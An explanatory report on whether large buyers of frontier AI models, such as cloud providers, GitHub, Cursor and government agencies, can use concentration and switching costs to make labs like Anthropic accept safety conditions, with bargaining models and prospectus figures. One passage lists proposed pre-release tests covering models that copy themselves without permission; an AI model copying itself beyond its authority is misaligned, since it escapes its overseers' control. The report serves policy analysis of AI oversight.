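# Buyer concentration and switching costs in the market for frontier AI models

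## Who buys access to frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A lab is a company that trains such models and sells access to them; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. The customer's software usually sends text over the internet to a model running on computers that belong to the lab or a cloud company, and the customer does not receive a copy of the model. The customer pays according to how much text goes in and comes out.

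Most customers are small, but a handful of organisations buy, resell or distribute access on such a large scale that losing any one of them would matter to a lab. Such a buyer might be able to make a lab accept a safety condition, meaning a contract term that requires the lab to test, limit or secure its models in a stated way. Whether it could, and whether it would keep that power if customers could easily move from one lab's model to another's, depends on who the large buyers are and what contracts they hold. This is hard to see from outside because access often changes hands several times before it reaches a user.

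In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of 4,520 organisations. An upstream organisation provides something a downstream one needs for its AI work, such as chips, data or a model. Some links run through a middleman. ByteDance, for instance, gets OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. Many companies also hold several positions in the network, as when a cloud provider trains its own models. The researchers caution that public documents omit private deals. This matters here because a safety condition would often be in a private contract.

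### One request, from the user to the lab

Application builders buy access to a model and resell it inside their own products. One example is the developer of an app that doctors use to write up consultations. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses an app of this sort to show how many organisations contribute to one product: one trains a general language model, the app's developer adapts it, and two hospitals supply records for the adaptation. In a simpler hypothetical case, the developer skips the adaptation and buys access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud marketplace where customers buy labs' models on their existing cloud accounts.

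When the doctor presses a button, the app sends the transcript and the developer's instructions to Bedrock. Claude produces a summary on Amazon's servers, and Bedrock returns it to the app.

The clinic has an agreement with the developer, and the developer has an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. But according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which collects the licence terms, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and the terms of use are an agreement between Anthropic and the developer. They allow the developer to build Claude into products for its own users, but not to resell the service without Anthropic's approval or use it to train a competing model. The developer and its users must also follow Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic may suspend access if they don't. This applies even to the doctor, who has no contract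 with Anthropic. A restriction that a lab places on what customers may do with its models is called a use limit.

AWS is the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, but customers who use Claude there contract with Anthropic. They also contract with Anthropic when they use Claude on Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024).

The clinic pays the developer, and the developer pays AWS. Amazon keeps a fee and the rest goes to Anthropic. One customer on the support forum AWS re:Post described an AWS invoice that listed Claude models "sold by Anthropic, PBC". Long Yue's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Reuters' reporting on Anthropic's share prospectus, puts the fee that Amazon and Google take at about 16 cents on the dollar. One benefit for the developer is a single set of accounts. AWS now checks for unusual spending on Claude alongside a customer's other cloud costs,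 with no setup required (AWS, 2026).

When a developer buys access to Claude through Amazon, it is not obvious who the buyer is. The developer holds the contract for Claude, while Amazon lists the model and bills the developer. Amazon is not a party to the licence the developer accepts, so if it wanted a safety condition from Anthropic, it would have to negotiate that separately.

### Four kinds of large buyer

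The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell labs' models to their own business customers. They are buyers only in a loose sense, and they and the labs pay each other. Amazon, for example, sells Claude through Bedrock and is one of Anthropic's investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade.

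Application builders are one group of buyers. They matter to labs because each gathers the demand of many users and decides which models those users see. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a large example. Its coding assistant, Copilot, lets programmers choose among models, and in mid-2026 GitHub's documentation listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese lab Moonshot. AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic itself host the Claude models for Copilot, so GitHub does not depend on any single host for them.

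A platform such as GitHub can also decide how much risk to accept in the models it offers. GitHub warns in its documentation that Moonshot's model may be less aligned than the others, with a higher risk of harmful output. It still offers the model, but runs its own content filters over it and advises customers to do their own evaluations before enabling it.

**Device makers** such as Apple can use a lab's model to run features of their phones and computers, most obviously the voice assistant. The maker's choice of model then applies to a whole range of devices, and users may not know which lab's model they are using.

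**Government agencies.** US agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). The Defense Department is the federal government's largest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that its requirements can spread beyond military systems and become rules in practice.

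Governments also have powers that no company has. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), by the procurement law scholar Tillipman, describes the federal government as the largest buyer, the rule writer and the gatekeeper. The paper adds that a lab can face the government's terms without signing a government contract. An agency imposes a requirement on a contractor, the contractor writes it into its agreement with a cloud company or reseller, and that company passes it on to the lab.

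### Concentration and the cost of leaving

Buyer concentration is the share of a seller's revenue that comes from its few largest customers, usually the top one, two or five. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two largest customers each accounted for 12% of its revenue in 2025, or 24% together. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers accounted for about 25%.

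The share of Anthropic's sales that goes to its two largest customers depends on who counts as a customer. Nearly half of its 2025 sales went through Amazon and Google. The top-two share is 24% if those companies count as resellers and roughly double that if they count as buyers. Both counts are defensible, because a dispute with a cloud company could disrupt sales to thousands of customers, but those customers might then buy from the lab directly.

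Concentration roughly indicates how much a lab would lose if a buyer left, but whether the buyer could easily leave depends on its switching cost. This is everything a customer spends or loses by moving from one supplier to another, including testing, rewriting and retraining. If the developer of the doctor's app has spent a year adjusting its instructions to the way Claude handles medical shorthand, it would have to redo and recheck that work on any other model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, says more generally that an application built around one model's idiosyncrasies may be costly to "transplant".

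Customers can protect themselves by multihoming, which means using several competing suppliers at once. For example, a bank might use one lab's model to answer customers and another's to write code. Multihoming is now normal among large firms. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large firms and found that 81% were testing or using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The sample was not random, and their employer, the venture capital firm a16z, has invested in OpenAI. The bank may still be unable to drop either lab quickly, because neither model has done the other's job there. Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising even as firms use more suppliers.

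Model routing software sends each request to one of several models according to price, quality, speed or availability. A router might automatically send a request to fix a typing error to a cheap model and a request to redesign a database to an expensive one. If the router already has a tested alternative from another lab for a task, moving the task to that lab can be as simple as changing a setting.

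A party's outside option is the best result it can get if the deal fails. Leverage is a buyer's ability to make a lab accept a contract term it would otherwise refuse, because refusing would leave the lab worse off than accepting.

### Conditions on the service and conditions on the lab

A safety condition on deployment covers only the service delivered to one buyer, while a safety condition on development covers how the lab trains, tests or releases models for everyone.

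A ban on training on the buyer's data is a deployment condition. The Bedrock terms bar Anthropic from training models on customers' inputs or the outputs they receive, and GitHub has equivalent agreements for Copilot. A lab that accepts such a ban gives up useful data, but it can still train whatever it likes on other data and release it when it likes. The ban is also weak evidence of a buyer's leverage when it is part of the lab's standard terms, which every customer gets without asking.

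Buyers' conditions do not always make a model safer. Under an agreement with GitHub, Anthropic keeps no data from most of the Claude features in Copilot, but Claude Fable 5 is an exception. Anthropic retains prompts and outputs from that model so that it can run classifiers, which are programs that look for harmful use. GitHub requires business customers to turn the model on before their staff can use it. A buyer who insisted on zero retention for Claude Fable 5 would be asking for more privacy but less monitoring for harmful use.

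A requirement for outside testing before any release is a development condition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a detailed version in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). It asked President Trump to make federal contracts conditional on the developer completing a government-designed evaluation before deployment and receiving a go-ahead for release. The rule would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The tests would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and could also cover other dangers, such as models that copy themselves without permission.

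A buyer who sets a condition on how a model is developed is asking for much more than one who wants their data kept out of training. A lab can exclude one customer's data and still use another's, but delaying a public release affects every customer. If a buyer requires a two-month evaluation before release, all customers get the model two months later, and the lab's revenue from them is delayed as well.

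### The case for purchasing as a safety lever

The idea of using public money this way is older than the current models. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described California's purchasing, backed by a state budget of about $310 billion, as a way to influence AI suppliers through policy. It also pointed to a coalition of public agencies that writes standards for responsible AI into its vendors' contracts.

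Recent proposals target the labs themselves, partly because of political frustration. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that Washington has little interest in mandates but might accept rewards. Under its proposed "AI Safety Charter", firms that lead on safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances and access to government datasets. Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead exclude labs that fail a test. Arbel concedes a difficulty that affects both plans. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a buyer who pays for high scores may be paying for capability, and there is not yet a simple, proven safety device that a contract could require.

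Tillipman cites Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act as a precedent for a purchasing rule that changes a product for everyone. Section 508 required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to build accessibility into their products than to keep separate federal and commercial versions, and other buyers began to ask for the same paperwork. The rule formally applied only to government sales, but in effect it governed how products were developed. Tillipman thinks evaluation of frontier models could go the same way, starting as an advantage in bidding and becoming a minimum requirement.

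Tillipman is nevertheless sceptical of governing AI through contracts. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) objects that a contract binds only its parties, that they can rewrite it without public debate, and that disputes often end months or years after the conduct that caused them. These objections mainly concern contracts meant to restrain the government's own use of AI. In a later article, Tillipman treats purchasing as a very effective way for the government to put pressure on suppliers, but questions its legitimacy, because the standard that decides a lab's fate may be a classified benchmark that outsiders cannot see or easily challenge.

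A buyer with that much influence might not use it for safety. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to draft federal purchasing rules that would bar an AI system from refusing a government request because of its supplier's own policies. EFF read the rules as requiring companies to disable safeguards that blocked such requests.

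## When a large customer can make a lab accept a condition

The idea that a large buyer can restrain a large seller is old in economics. In *American Capitalism* (1952), Galbraith argued that the best answer to economic power is "countervailing power" on the other side of the market. A chain store, for example, buys for many shops at once, so it can resist a big food company when a single grocer cannot. Galbraith recalled in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) that the textbook view at the time was that competition among sellers would protect the consumer.

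An application builder that buys model access for thousands of users looks a lot like a chain store. But chain stores mostly wanted lower prices, and it is unclear whether a buyer could get a safety condition the same way, or how large the buyer would have to be.

### Power and dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson explained this kind of power more exactly in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which proposes that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends on A more if B cares a lot about what A provides, and less if B can get it elsewhere. For example, a home builder who badly wants a loan depends on the lender, but much less so if other lenders offer similar terms. Emerson objected to calling a person or group powerful in general, because someone may dominate one party and defer to another.

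Buyer concentration measures only part of a lab's dependence on a large customer. A lab might get a tenth of its revenue from one company and still depend on it very little if other customers are waiting to use the same computers.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome. A can have this power without using it, and outsiders can observe it only when A demands something B does not want to do. If a large customer has never asked a lab for a safety condition, nobody can infer from its contracts that such a request would have failed.

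A dissatisfied customer can leave or complain, options that Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice" in 1970. Blois, in *‘Exit, voice and loyalty’ in business to business markets*, argues that Hirschman's analysis needs further development before it fits companies that sell to other companies. One complication is that a business can move only some of its work to another lab. Asking for a safety condition is a use of voice, and a lab has more reason to listen if the customer could also leave. But a customer who can leave very easily may not bother to ask.

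### Two tests

A buyer's threat to leave works only if the buyer really would leave and the lab would rather accept the condition than lose the buyer.

The cost test is about the lab. The lab yields if the condition costs it less than losing the buyer would.

The credibility test is about the buyer. The threat is credible if the buyer values the condition more than leaving would cost.

Each test compares two amounts for the same party, so it doesn't matter whether the buyer or the lab would lose more from a split. In a lecture on deterrence in *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the party that carries it out. A buyer that would lose $3 million by leaving can credibly threaten a lab that would lose $500,000, if the condition is worth more than $3 million to the buyer.

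Much of the cost of leaving a lab is usually switching cost, which Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces to investments specific to one seller. The customer pays most of this cost once, whereas a safety condition may be worth something every year. Suppose changing labs costs a customer $3 million and the condition is worth $1 million a year. The customer's threat to leave is credible if it expects to need the model for four years, but not for two.

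### A worked example

Suppose a lab has revenue of $100 million a year, and one buyer accounts for $5 million of it. The lab's margin is 50%, so it makes $2.5 million a year from this buyer. If the buyer leaves, the lab can resell 80% of the freed computing capacity at the same price and stop paying for the rest. It then loses a fifth of the $2.5 million:

$5 million × 0.5 × 0.2 = $0.5 million a year

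The lab would accept a condition that costs it $0.2 million a year, such as extra monitoring of the buyer's own service. It would refuse one that costs $2 million, such as delaying every release while an outside body tests the model. Other buyers would get different results:

| Buyer's yearly spending with the lab | Freed capacity the lab can resell | Lab's yearly loss if the buyer leaves | Accepts the $0.2m condition? | Accepts the $2m condition? |
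|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | 80% | $0.5m | Yes | No |
| $1.25m | 80% | $0.125m | No | No |
| $5m | None | $2.5m | Yes | Yes |
| $12m | 80% | $1.2m | Yes | No |
| $12m | None | $6m | Yes | Yes |

The $1.25 million row shows the original buyer after it splits its spending equally among four labs. The $12 million buyer has the same share of revenue as each of Anthropic's two largest customers had in 2025. It can get both conditions if the lab cannot resell the capacity, but only the cheaper one if the lab can resell 80% of it. A $5 million buyer can also get both when resale is impossible. In this example, the lab's ability to resell matters more than the buyer's size, and scarce computing capacity strengthens the lab's position.

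A development condition reduces what a lab makes on all its sales by some percentage. The lab accepts the condition if that percentage is smaller than the buyer's share of revenue multiplied by the share of freed capacity that the lab can't resell. For the $5 million buyer with 80% resale, this threshold is 5% × 20%, or 1%. The $2 million condition takes 4% of the $50 million that the lab makes on all its sales, so the lab refuses. The lab's margin doesn't affect the result because it changes both sides of the comparison equally.

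Deployment conditions are much easier for a buyer to win. The lab would accept a condition that costs it up to 20% of what it makes from this buyer, and the $0.2 million condition costs it 8%.

The example leaves out several things. A lab with long contracts for its computers would have to keep paying for any capacity it couldn't resell, so it would lose $1 million rather than $0.5 million when the $5 million buyer left. A well-known customer's departure might also prompt others to leave. But if the lab accepts one buyer's condition, others may ask for the same, which gives it more reason to refuse.

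The cost of a condition can also change. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for the ways a weaker party makes a demand less painful to meet, and gave improved plant efficiency as an industrial example. If the lab automated most of the outside tests, the $2 million condition might cost only $0.4 million, and the $5 million buyer could then get the lab to accept it.

Buyers too small to make a lab accept a condition alone could act together. Emerson considered coalitions one of the main ways weaker parties restore the balance, and cited organised labour. If the lab could still resell 80% of the capacity, five buyers of $5 million each would put $2.5 million of its yearly profit at risk, which is enough for the $2 million condition. The lab would probably also find it harder to resell that much capacity at once. However, the five buyers would have to act as one, because in Emerson's terms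 they are not a coalition if each merely has another supplier to turn to.

A buyer's leverage may shrink after it becomes visible, because labs can respond to it. Emerson's theory predicts that a lab that depends heavily on one buyer will try to find others. The lab might also offer the buyer early access or special prices, so that the buyer has more to lose by leaving. Labs could also agree among themselves to refuse a condition, although competition law might prevent this.

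### What cheap switching does

Lower switching costs make it easier for a buyer to pass the credibility test. The buyer that would pay $3 million to change labs can't credibly threaten to leave over a condition it values at $1 million a year for two years. If it tests a second lab's model in advance and installs routing software, the cost of moving might fall to $0.5 million, and its current lab would then have good reason to believe the threat.

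But low switching costs also make the cost test harder to pass, because they reduce what the lab has to lose. This is partly because they encourage buyers to split their spending. If the $5 million buyer divides its spending equally among four labs, it puts only $0.125 million of each lab's yearly profit at risk. Each lab would then refuse the $0.2 million condition, even though the buyer could leave immediately.

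A lab can also replace a lost customer more easily when other labs' customers face low switching costs. Klemperer notes that when switching costs are high, companies tend to concentrate on their established customers and compete less aggressively for their rivals' buyers. Low switching costs should have the opposite effect, so a lab that loses one buyer could recruit another from a competitor, perhaps the one the first buyer went to.

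Finally, customers who can leave at any time are worth less to a lab. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes market share as a valuable asset because it represents a stock of locked-in buyers, who will probably keep buying, often at higher prices. If customers can move freely, a lab can't count on keeping them whether or not it accepts a condition. The size of this effect is uncertain. In most theoretical models, switching costs raise sellers' profits, but Klemperer found little convincing empirical evidence.

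A buyer should thus have the most leverage when it gives most of its business to one lab but keeps a tested alternative ready, so that it could move its spending quickly. The alternative costs money to maintain, and relying on one lab exposes the buyer to that lab's outages and price rises. A buyer that cares mainly about reliability might prefer to split its spending, even though it would lose the leverage.

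Splitting weakens a buyer's demand when the condition has a fixed cost, such as a separate secure facility or an evaluation before every release. It makes no difference when the cost falls in proportion to the buyer's spending at each lab. For example, if the $0.2 million pays for a check on each of the buyer's requests, each of the four labs would handle a quarter of the requests and pay $0.05 million. That is less than the $0.125 million at risk, so all four would agree.

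The buyer could also promise to move its whole $5 million to whichever labs accept. After allowing for resale, the business is worth $0.5 million a year to a lab that gets all of it, so one lab would accept a condition that costs it $0.2 million. A second lab would also accept, because half of the business is worth $0.25 million. A third lab would not, because one-third of the business is worth only about $0.17 million. The buyer would get its condition but would use two labs instead of four.

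A buyer is also in a stronger position to ask for a condition before it builds a product on a model, because switching becomes expensive afterward. Sellers compete hardest for customers before lock-in, with introductory offers and low prices, and they may be equally flexible about safety terms. Farrell and Klemperer point out that contracts often cover only the present, even when both sides expect a long relationship. A condition in a one-year contract may therefore disappear at renewal, when the buyer has less leverage.

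Sellers create some switching costs themselves. Klemperer's examples include frequent-flyer programmes and Gillette's repeated redesigns of its razors to keep competitors' blades from fitting. A lab could do something similar with volume discounts or features that work only with its own models.

### Why a buyer might take a discount instead

The cost test gives the most a lab would concede, but the actual bargain may fall well short of that. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) offers a way to predict the bargain between two rational people who have equal bargaining skill and fully know each other's preferences. He measured each person's gain relative to making no deal, and showed that under a few general assumptions the solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. When the two can pay each other in money, each ends up with the same profit.

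In the worked example, the lab gains $0.5 million a year by keeping the $5 million buyer. If the buyer would lose $0.1 million a year by leaving, their joint gain from staying together is $0.6 million. Under Nash's solution each gets $0.3 million, so the lab concedes $0.2 million. If leaving would instead cost the buyer $0.7 million a year, each would get $0.6 million, and the buyer would concede $0.1 million to the lab. A lower switching cost therefore improves the buyer's terms, as long as the lab's gain from keeping the buyer does not fall too.

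If a buyer and a lab can trade money freely, they will include a safety condition only if it is worth more to the buyer than it costs the lab. The buyer's leverage mainly determines who pays, so it may do little to improve safety. Suppose the condition that costs the lab $0.2 million is worth only $0.1 million to the buyer. Both would be better off if the lab offered a $0.15 million discount instead. If a condition costs the lab $2 million and is worth $3 million to the buyer, the buyer can get it without any threat by paying the lab $2.5 million.

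A large customer may undervalue a safety condition because many of the people it protects are not party to the deal. If outside testing prevents a model from helping with a cyberattack, most of the benefit may go to the people who would have been attacked. A customer that counts only its own benefit would value the testing at much less than its full worth, and might well prefer a discount to the testing.

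A buyer can avoid this outcome by making the condition impossible to trade away. Slantchev lists reducing one's own freedom of action as a way to make a commitment credible. A company's board could forbid its staff to buy from any lab that has not completed an outside evaluation. The purchasing manager then couldn't accept a discount in exchange for dropping the evaluation requirement, and the lab would know it. The company would lose some flexibility, especially if no suitable lab had completed an evaluation.

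Nash's assumptions also limit how much the result can predict. A lab may not know what a condition is worth to a buyer, and a buyer rarely knows how much capacity the lab could resell, so either might bluff. The 1950 model also assumes that neither side can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the analysis to situations involving threats. This is closer to real disputes, where a lab might cut off a customer mid-project or a customer might criticise the lab in public.

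### What else has to be true

A buyer that passes both tests may still not get a safer model, for example because no lab is willing to accept the condition. If the buyer leaves one lab for another that also refuses, it incurs the switching cost without getting what it asked for. If every lab expects the others to refuse, none has to worry much about losing the buyer.

But only one lab has to break this pattern, and a smaller lab may have good reason to. For a lab with $10 million in revenue and the same 50% margin, a development condition that takes 4% of profit would cost $0.2 million, compared with $2 million for the larger lab. The $5 million buyer would be worth at least $0.5 million to the small lab, and more if it has spare capacity. The small lab's model may be worse, however, which would add to the buyer's switching costs. The buyer could also run an open-weight model, whose developer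 publishes its parameters for download, and do its own monitoring without any lab's agreement. It could not impose a development condition this way, because the developer has already trained and released the model.

The buyer also has to be able to check that the lab complies, because a lab could accept a condition and then ignore it. A customer who sees only the text going in and out of a model knows very little about how the lab trained it. Suppose the only penalty for a breach is that the buyer leaves, which would cost the lab $0.5 million. If the condition costs $0.2 million to meet, the lab has a financial reason to comply only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 40%.

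This objection is much weaker for some conditions than for others. A release date is public, and an outside evaluator can confirm that it tested a model before release. Confirming that a lab did not train on certain data is much harder. Larger buyers also need less certainty that they would discover a breach. If discovery would cost the lab $6 million, a 4% chance of it is enough to make the lab honour the $0.2 million condition, but the $2 million condition requires a chance of more than one in three. A buyer could increase the lab's potential loss further by writing financial penalties into the contract.

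Finally, a condition achieves little if people can easily get around it. A company might insist on a closely monitored model, but its staff might use personal accounts with another lab because the answers come faster. If an application builder's condition delays new models by two months, programmers may move to a rival coding assistant that offers those models on the day of release. The builder would lose revenue, and the programmers would be using models without the condition anyway.

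A company can block other AI services on its own computers, although it can't control what staff do on their phones. It can also choose conditions that give staff less reason to look elsewhere. They will notice if the model refuses more requests, but may not notice better security around its parameters. A development condition that a lab accepts also covers a staff member's personal account with that lab, as well as the company's.

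Competitors are harder to deal with because the buyer has no authority over them, and any sales it expects to lose to them reduce the condition's value. If a condition is worth $1 million a year but would cost the buyer $0.8 million a year in lost business, its net value is only $0.2 million, and the buyer's threat to leave is credible only if leaving costs less than that. A delay that also applied to the lab's other customers would do less damage, but the buyer would still lose users to products that run on other labs' models.

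## Anthropic's largest customers

Anthropic had to disclose how much it depends on its largest customers before it could sell shares to the public. It did so in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, and in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November. Anthropic (2026) completed the share sale on 20 November at $83 a share. It has not named the customers, but the figures give a good idea of what it would lose if one of them left.

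### Two customers, then five

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Its two largest customers each supplied 12% of that revenue, or about $550 million. McEachran reports that in the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers together supplied about 25% of revenue, and no customer supplied more than 10%.

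The five customers accounted for 25% of Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September, so they paid about $8.3 billion. The accounts in the October filing ended on 30 June, but some of the customer figures ran to 30 September, as Rijo explains in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Applying the 25% share to first-half revenue of $16.3 billion would give about $4.1 billion, which is too low.

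The split for the third quarter alone is less certain. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company research firm, attributes 79% of third-quarter revenue to customers outside the top five, which leaves 21% for the top five. Its revenue figures match those in the amendment, and its nine-month share matches McEachran's. But it gives no source for the 79%, and it reports the same percentage for the share of nine-month revenue that came from usage fees, so one of the two could be an error. The 79% is at least plausible. If the same five companies led all year, their share of revenue would have fallen from about 29% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter.

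| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share from the largest customers | Average per large customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6bn | Two customers, 24% together | $0.55bn |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2bn | Five customers, about 25% together | $1.7bn |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | Five customers, 21% together (Sacra) | $0.7bn |

Large customers may have spent more even as their share of Anthropic's revenue fell. A company that paid Anthropic $550 million in 2025 could have paid six times as much in the first nine months of 2026 and still accounted for just under 10% of its revenue in that period. Anthropic told investors that it expects to keep earning much of its revenue from a few customers, and that some customers' shares may rise.

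Anthropic has many other substantial buyers below the top five. Rijo counts more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, including about 250 that brought in more than $10 million. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) adds that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year. Those companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter, so they have little reason to fight over the price of Claude. Application builders are likely to ask about price first, because model access can be one of their largest costs.

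### Contracts that customers can leave

Usage-based fees brought in about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many of the contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with limited or no notice. Under such a contract, a large buyer can carry out a threat to leave without a breach, and it can start by moving only part of its work.

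Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers large customers lower prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Its contracted future revenue was $10.8 billion at the end of June, and Sacra puts it at $13.8 billion three months later. That is a 28% rise in a quarter when revenue grew 47%. The $13.8 billion equals about 75 days of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

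A buyer that signs a minimum commitment loses much of its ability to threaten to leave until the contract ends, so it should ask for any safety condition before signing. However, Anthropic also offers the discount at that stage.

Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts together reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 5% of second-quarter revenue. Anthropic did not say how much of the reduction came from discounts that individual customers negotiated and how much from price cuts that everyone received.

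### Cursor and GitHub Copilot

The best-known guess is that the two large customers of 2025 were Cursor, an AI code editor, and GitHub Copilot. In August 2025 VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two products accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue. But according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the prospectus, when The Information reported the $1.2 billion, it described the customers' identities as unconfirmed and the two names as a guess by some investors.

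Two shares of 12% come to about $1.1 billion for 2025, which seems to fit the earlier figures. But those figures were annualised, meaning that revenue over a short recent period was scaled up to a year. On that basis, the two customers in the earlier figures supplied 30% of revenue in mid-2025, while the two 12% customers supplied 24% over the whole year. The pairs could be the same, with their share falling as Anthropic grew, or they could be different, so the identification remains speculation.

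Whoever the two customers were, Cursor and GitHub are both prominent buyers of Claude, and both would have trouble enforcing a safety condition. 程 notes that Cursor, like GitHub's Copilot, offers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI alongside Claude. This makes a threat to leave credible, and VentureBeat thought either company could switch relatively easily.

Cursor's model menu undermines any condition it places on Anthropic that would delay new Claude models or make them refuse more requests. If Cursor persuaded Anthropic to delay new models for outside testing, programmers could switch to an untested OpenAI model without changing editors. Cursor could demand the same delay from every lab, but then some of its users would probably move to Copilot.

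Cursor also has its own model, Composer 2.5, which it built on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. Cursor can send some requests to Composer, which gives it a better outside option when it negotiates with Anthropic. But having its own model also makes Cursor an awkward advocate for development conditions, because Anthropic could reasonably ask whether Composer had passed the tests that Cursor wanted for Claude.

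Anthropic also competes with these customers by selling its own coding product, Claude Code, to the same programmers. If a builder stopped offering Claude, some of its users might go to Anthropic directly, in which case Anthropic would lose less revenue than the builder had been paying it. Competition can also give a builder a reason to leave that is unrelated to safety. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

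Application builders are better placed to obtain conditions on deployment, such as GitHub's agreement that Anthropic keep no data from most Copilot features. Neither GitHub nor Cursor has publicly said that it asked Anthropic to change how it trains or releases models.

### How quickly growth replaces a lost customer

A customer that supplies 12% of revenue sounds indispensable, but a lab that is growing fast enough can make up the loss in weeks. If a 12% customer leaves, the remaining 88% has to grow by 13.6% to bring revenue back to its old level. The time this takes is:

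days = T × ln(1 / (1 − s)) ÷ ln(G)

Here *s* is the lost customer's share of revenue, *G* is the factor by which revenue grows over *T* days, and ln is the natural logarithm. At 2025's twelvefold yearly growth, revenue would recover from the loss of a 12% customer in 365 × 0.128 ÷ 2.485, or about 19 days. For an average top-five customer in the third quarter of 2026, with 4.2% of revenue and growth of 47% a quarter, recovery would take about 10 days. Using the firmer nine-month share of 5% instead of Sacra's figure gives 12 days.

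| Growth in revenue | Days to replace a 4.2% customer | Days to replace a 12% customer |
|---|---|---|
| Twelvefold a year (2025) | 6 | 19 |
| 47% a quarter (third quarter of 2026) | 10 | 30 |
| 3.5% a month | 38 | 113 |
| 20% a year | 86 | 256 |

The calculation assumes that revenue grows smoothly and that revenue from the remaining customers grows as fast as total revenue. The second assumption was reasonable in 2025. A source told VentureBeat that Anthropic's business had grown more than elevenfold in a year excluding its two largest customers. At that rate, replacing the revenue from a customer that accounts for 12% of the total would still take only 19 days.

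The assumption of smooth growth is less accurate for 2026. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), a blog post for software companies, estimates from Anthropic's published figures that revenue grew only 3% to 4% a month in August and September. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July, which would mean growth picked up sharply in October. Anthropic would have taken much longer to replace the revenue from a customer that left in August than from one that left at the end of September.

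Calling the lost customer "replaced" is also misleading. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a month and loses a customer worth $12 million of that, and growth brings it back to $100 million a month nineteen days later. If the customer had stayed and grown with the others, the lab would by then be earning about $114 million a month. It is still 12% below that level, and growth alone won't close the gap.

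The gap closes if the lab is short of computing capacity and can resell the departing customer's share to others who were waiting. Anthropic seems to have been short in the third quarter, when it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) explains that Anthropic rents this more expensive capacity when demand or research needs exceed what it arranged in advance. The top five customers paid an average of about $0.7 billion each that quarter. If one had left, Anthropic could have given the capacity to other customers or rented less at the high price, so its net loss would probably have been well below $0.7 billion. A precise estimate would require knowing how the short-term capacity was split between customers and research.

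Large buyers gain leverage when a lab's growth slows. A lab growing 20% a year needs more than eight months to replace a customer that provides 12% of its revenue. Meanwhile, it has to keep paying for computers it committed to years earlier, and fewer new customers are waiting to use them.

Small customers could not easily replace the spending of a large one. SaaStr reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, on more than 85,000 US businesses. The top 1% of firms account for 80% of what these businesses spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, the typical firm in that group spent $9,568 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $15.70. It would take about 600 median firms to match the AI spending of one top firm with the same number of employees. Start-ups and technology companies are overrepresented among Ramp's customers, so the gap may be smaller in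 the whole economy.

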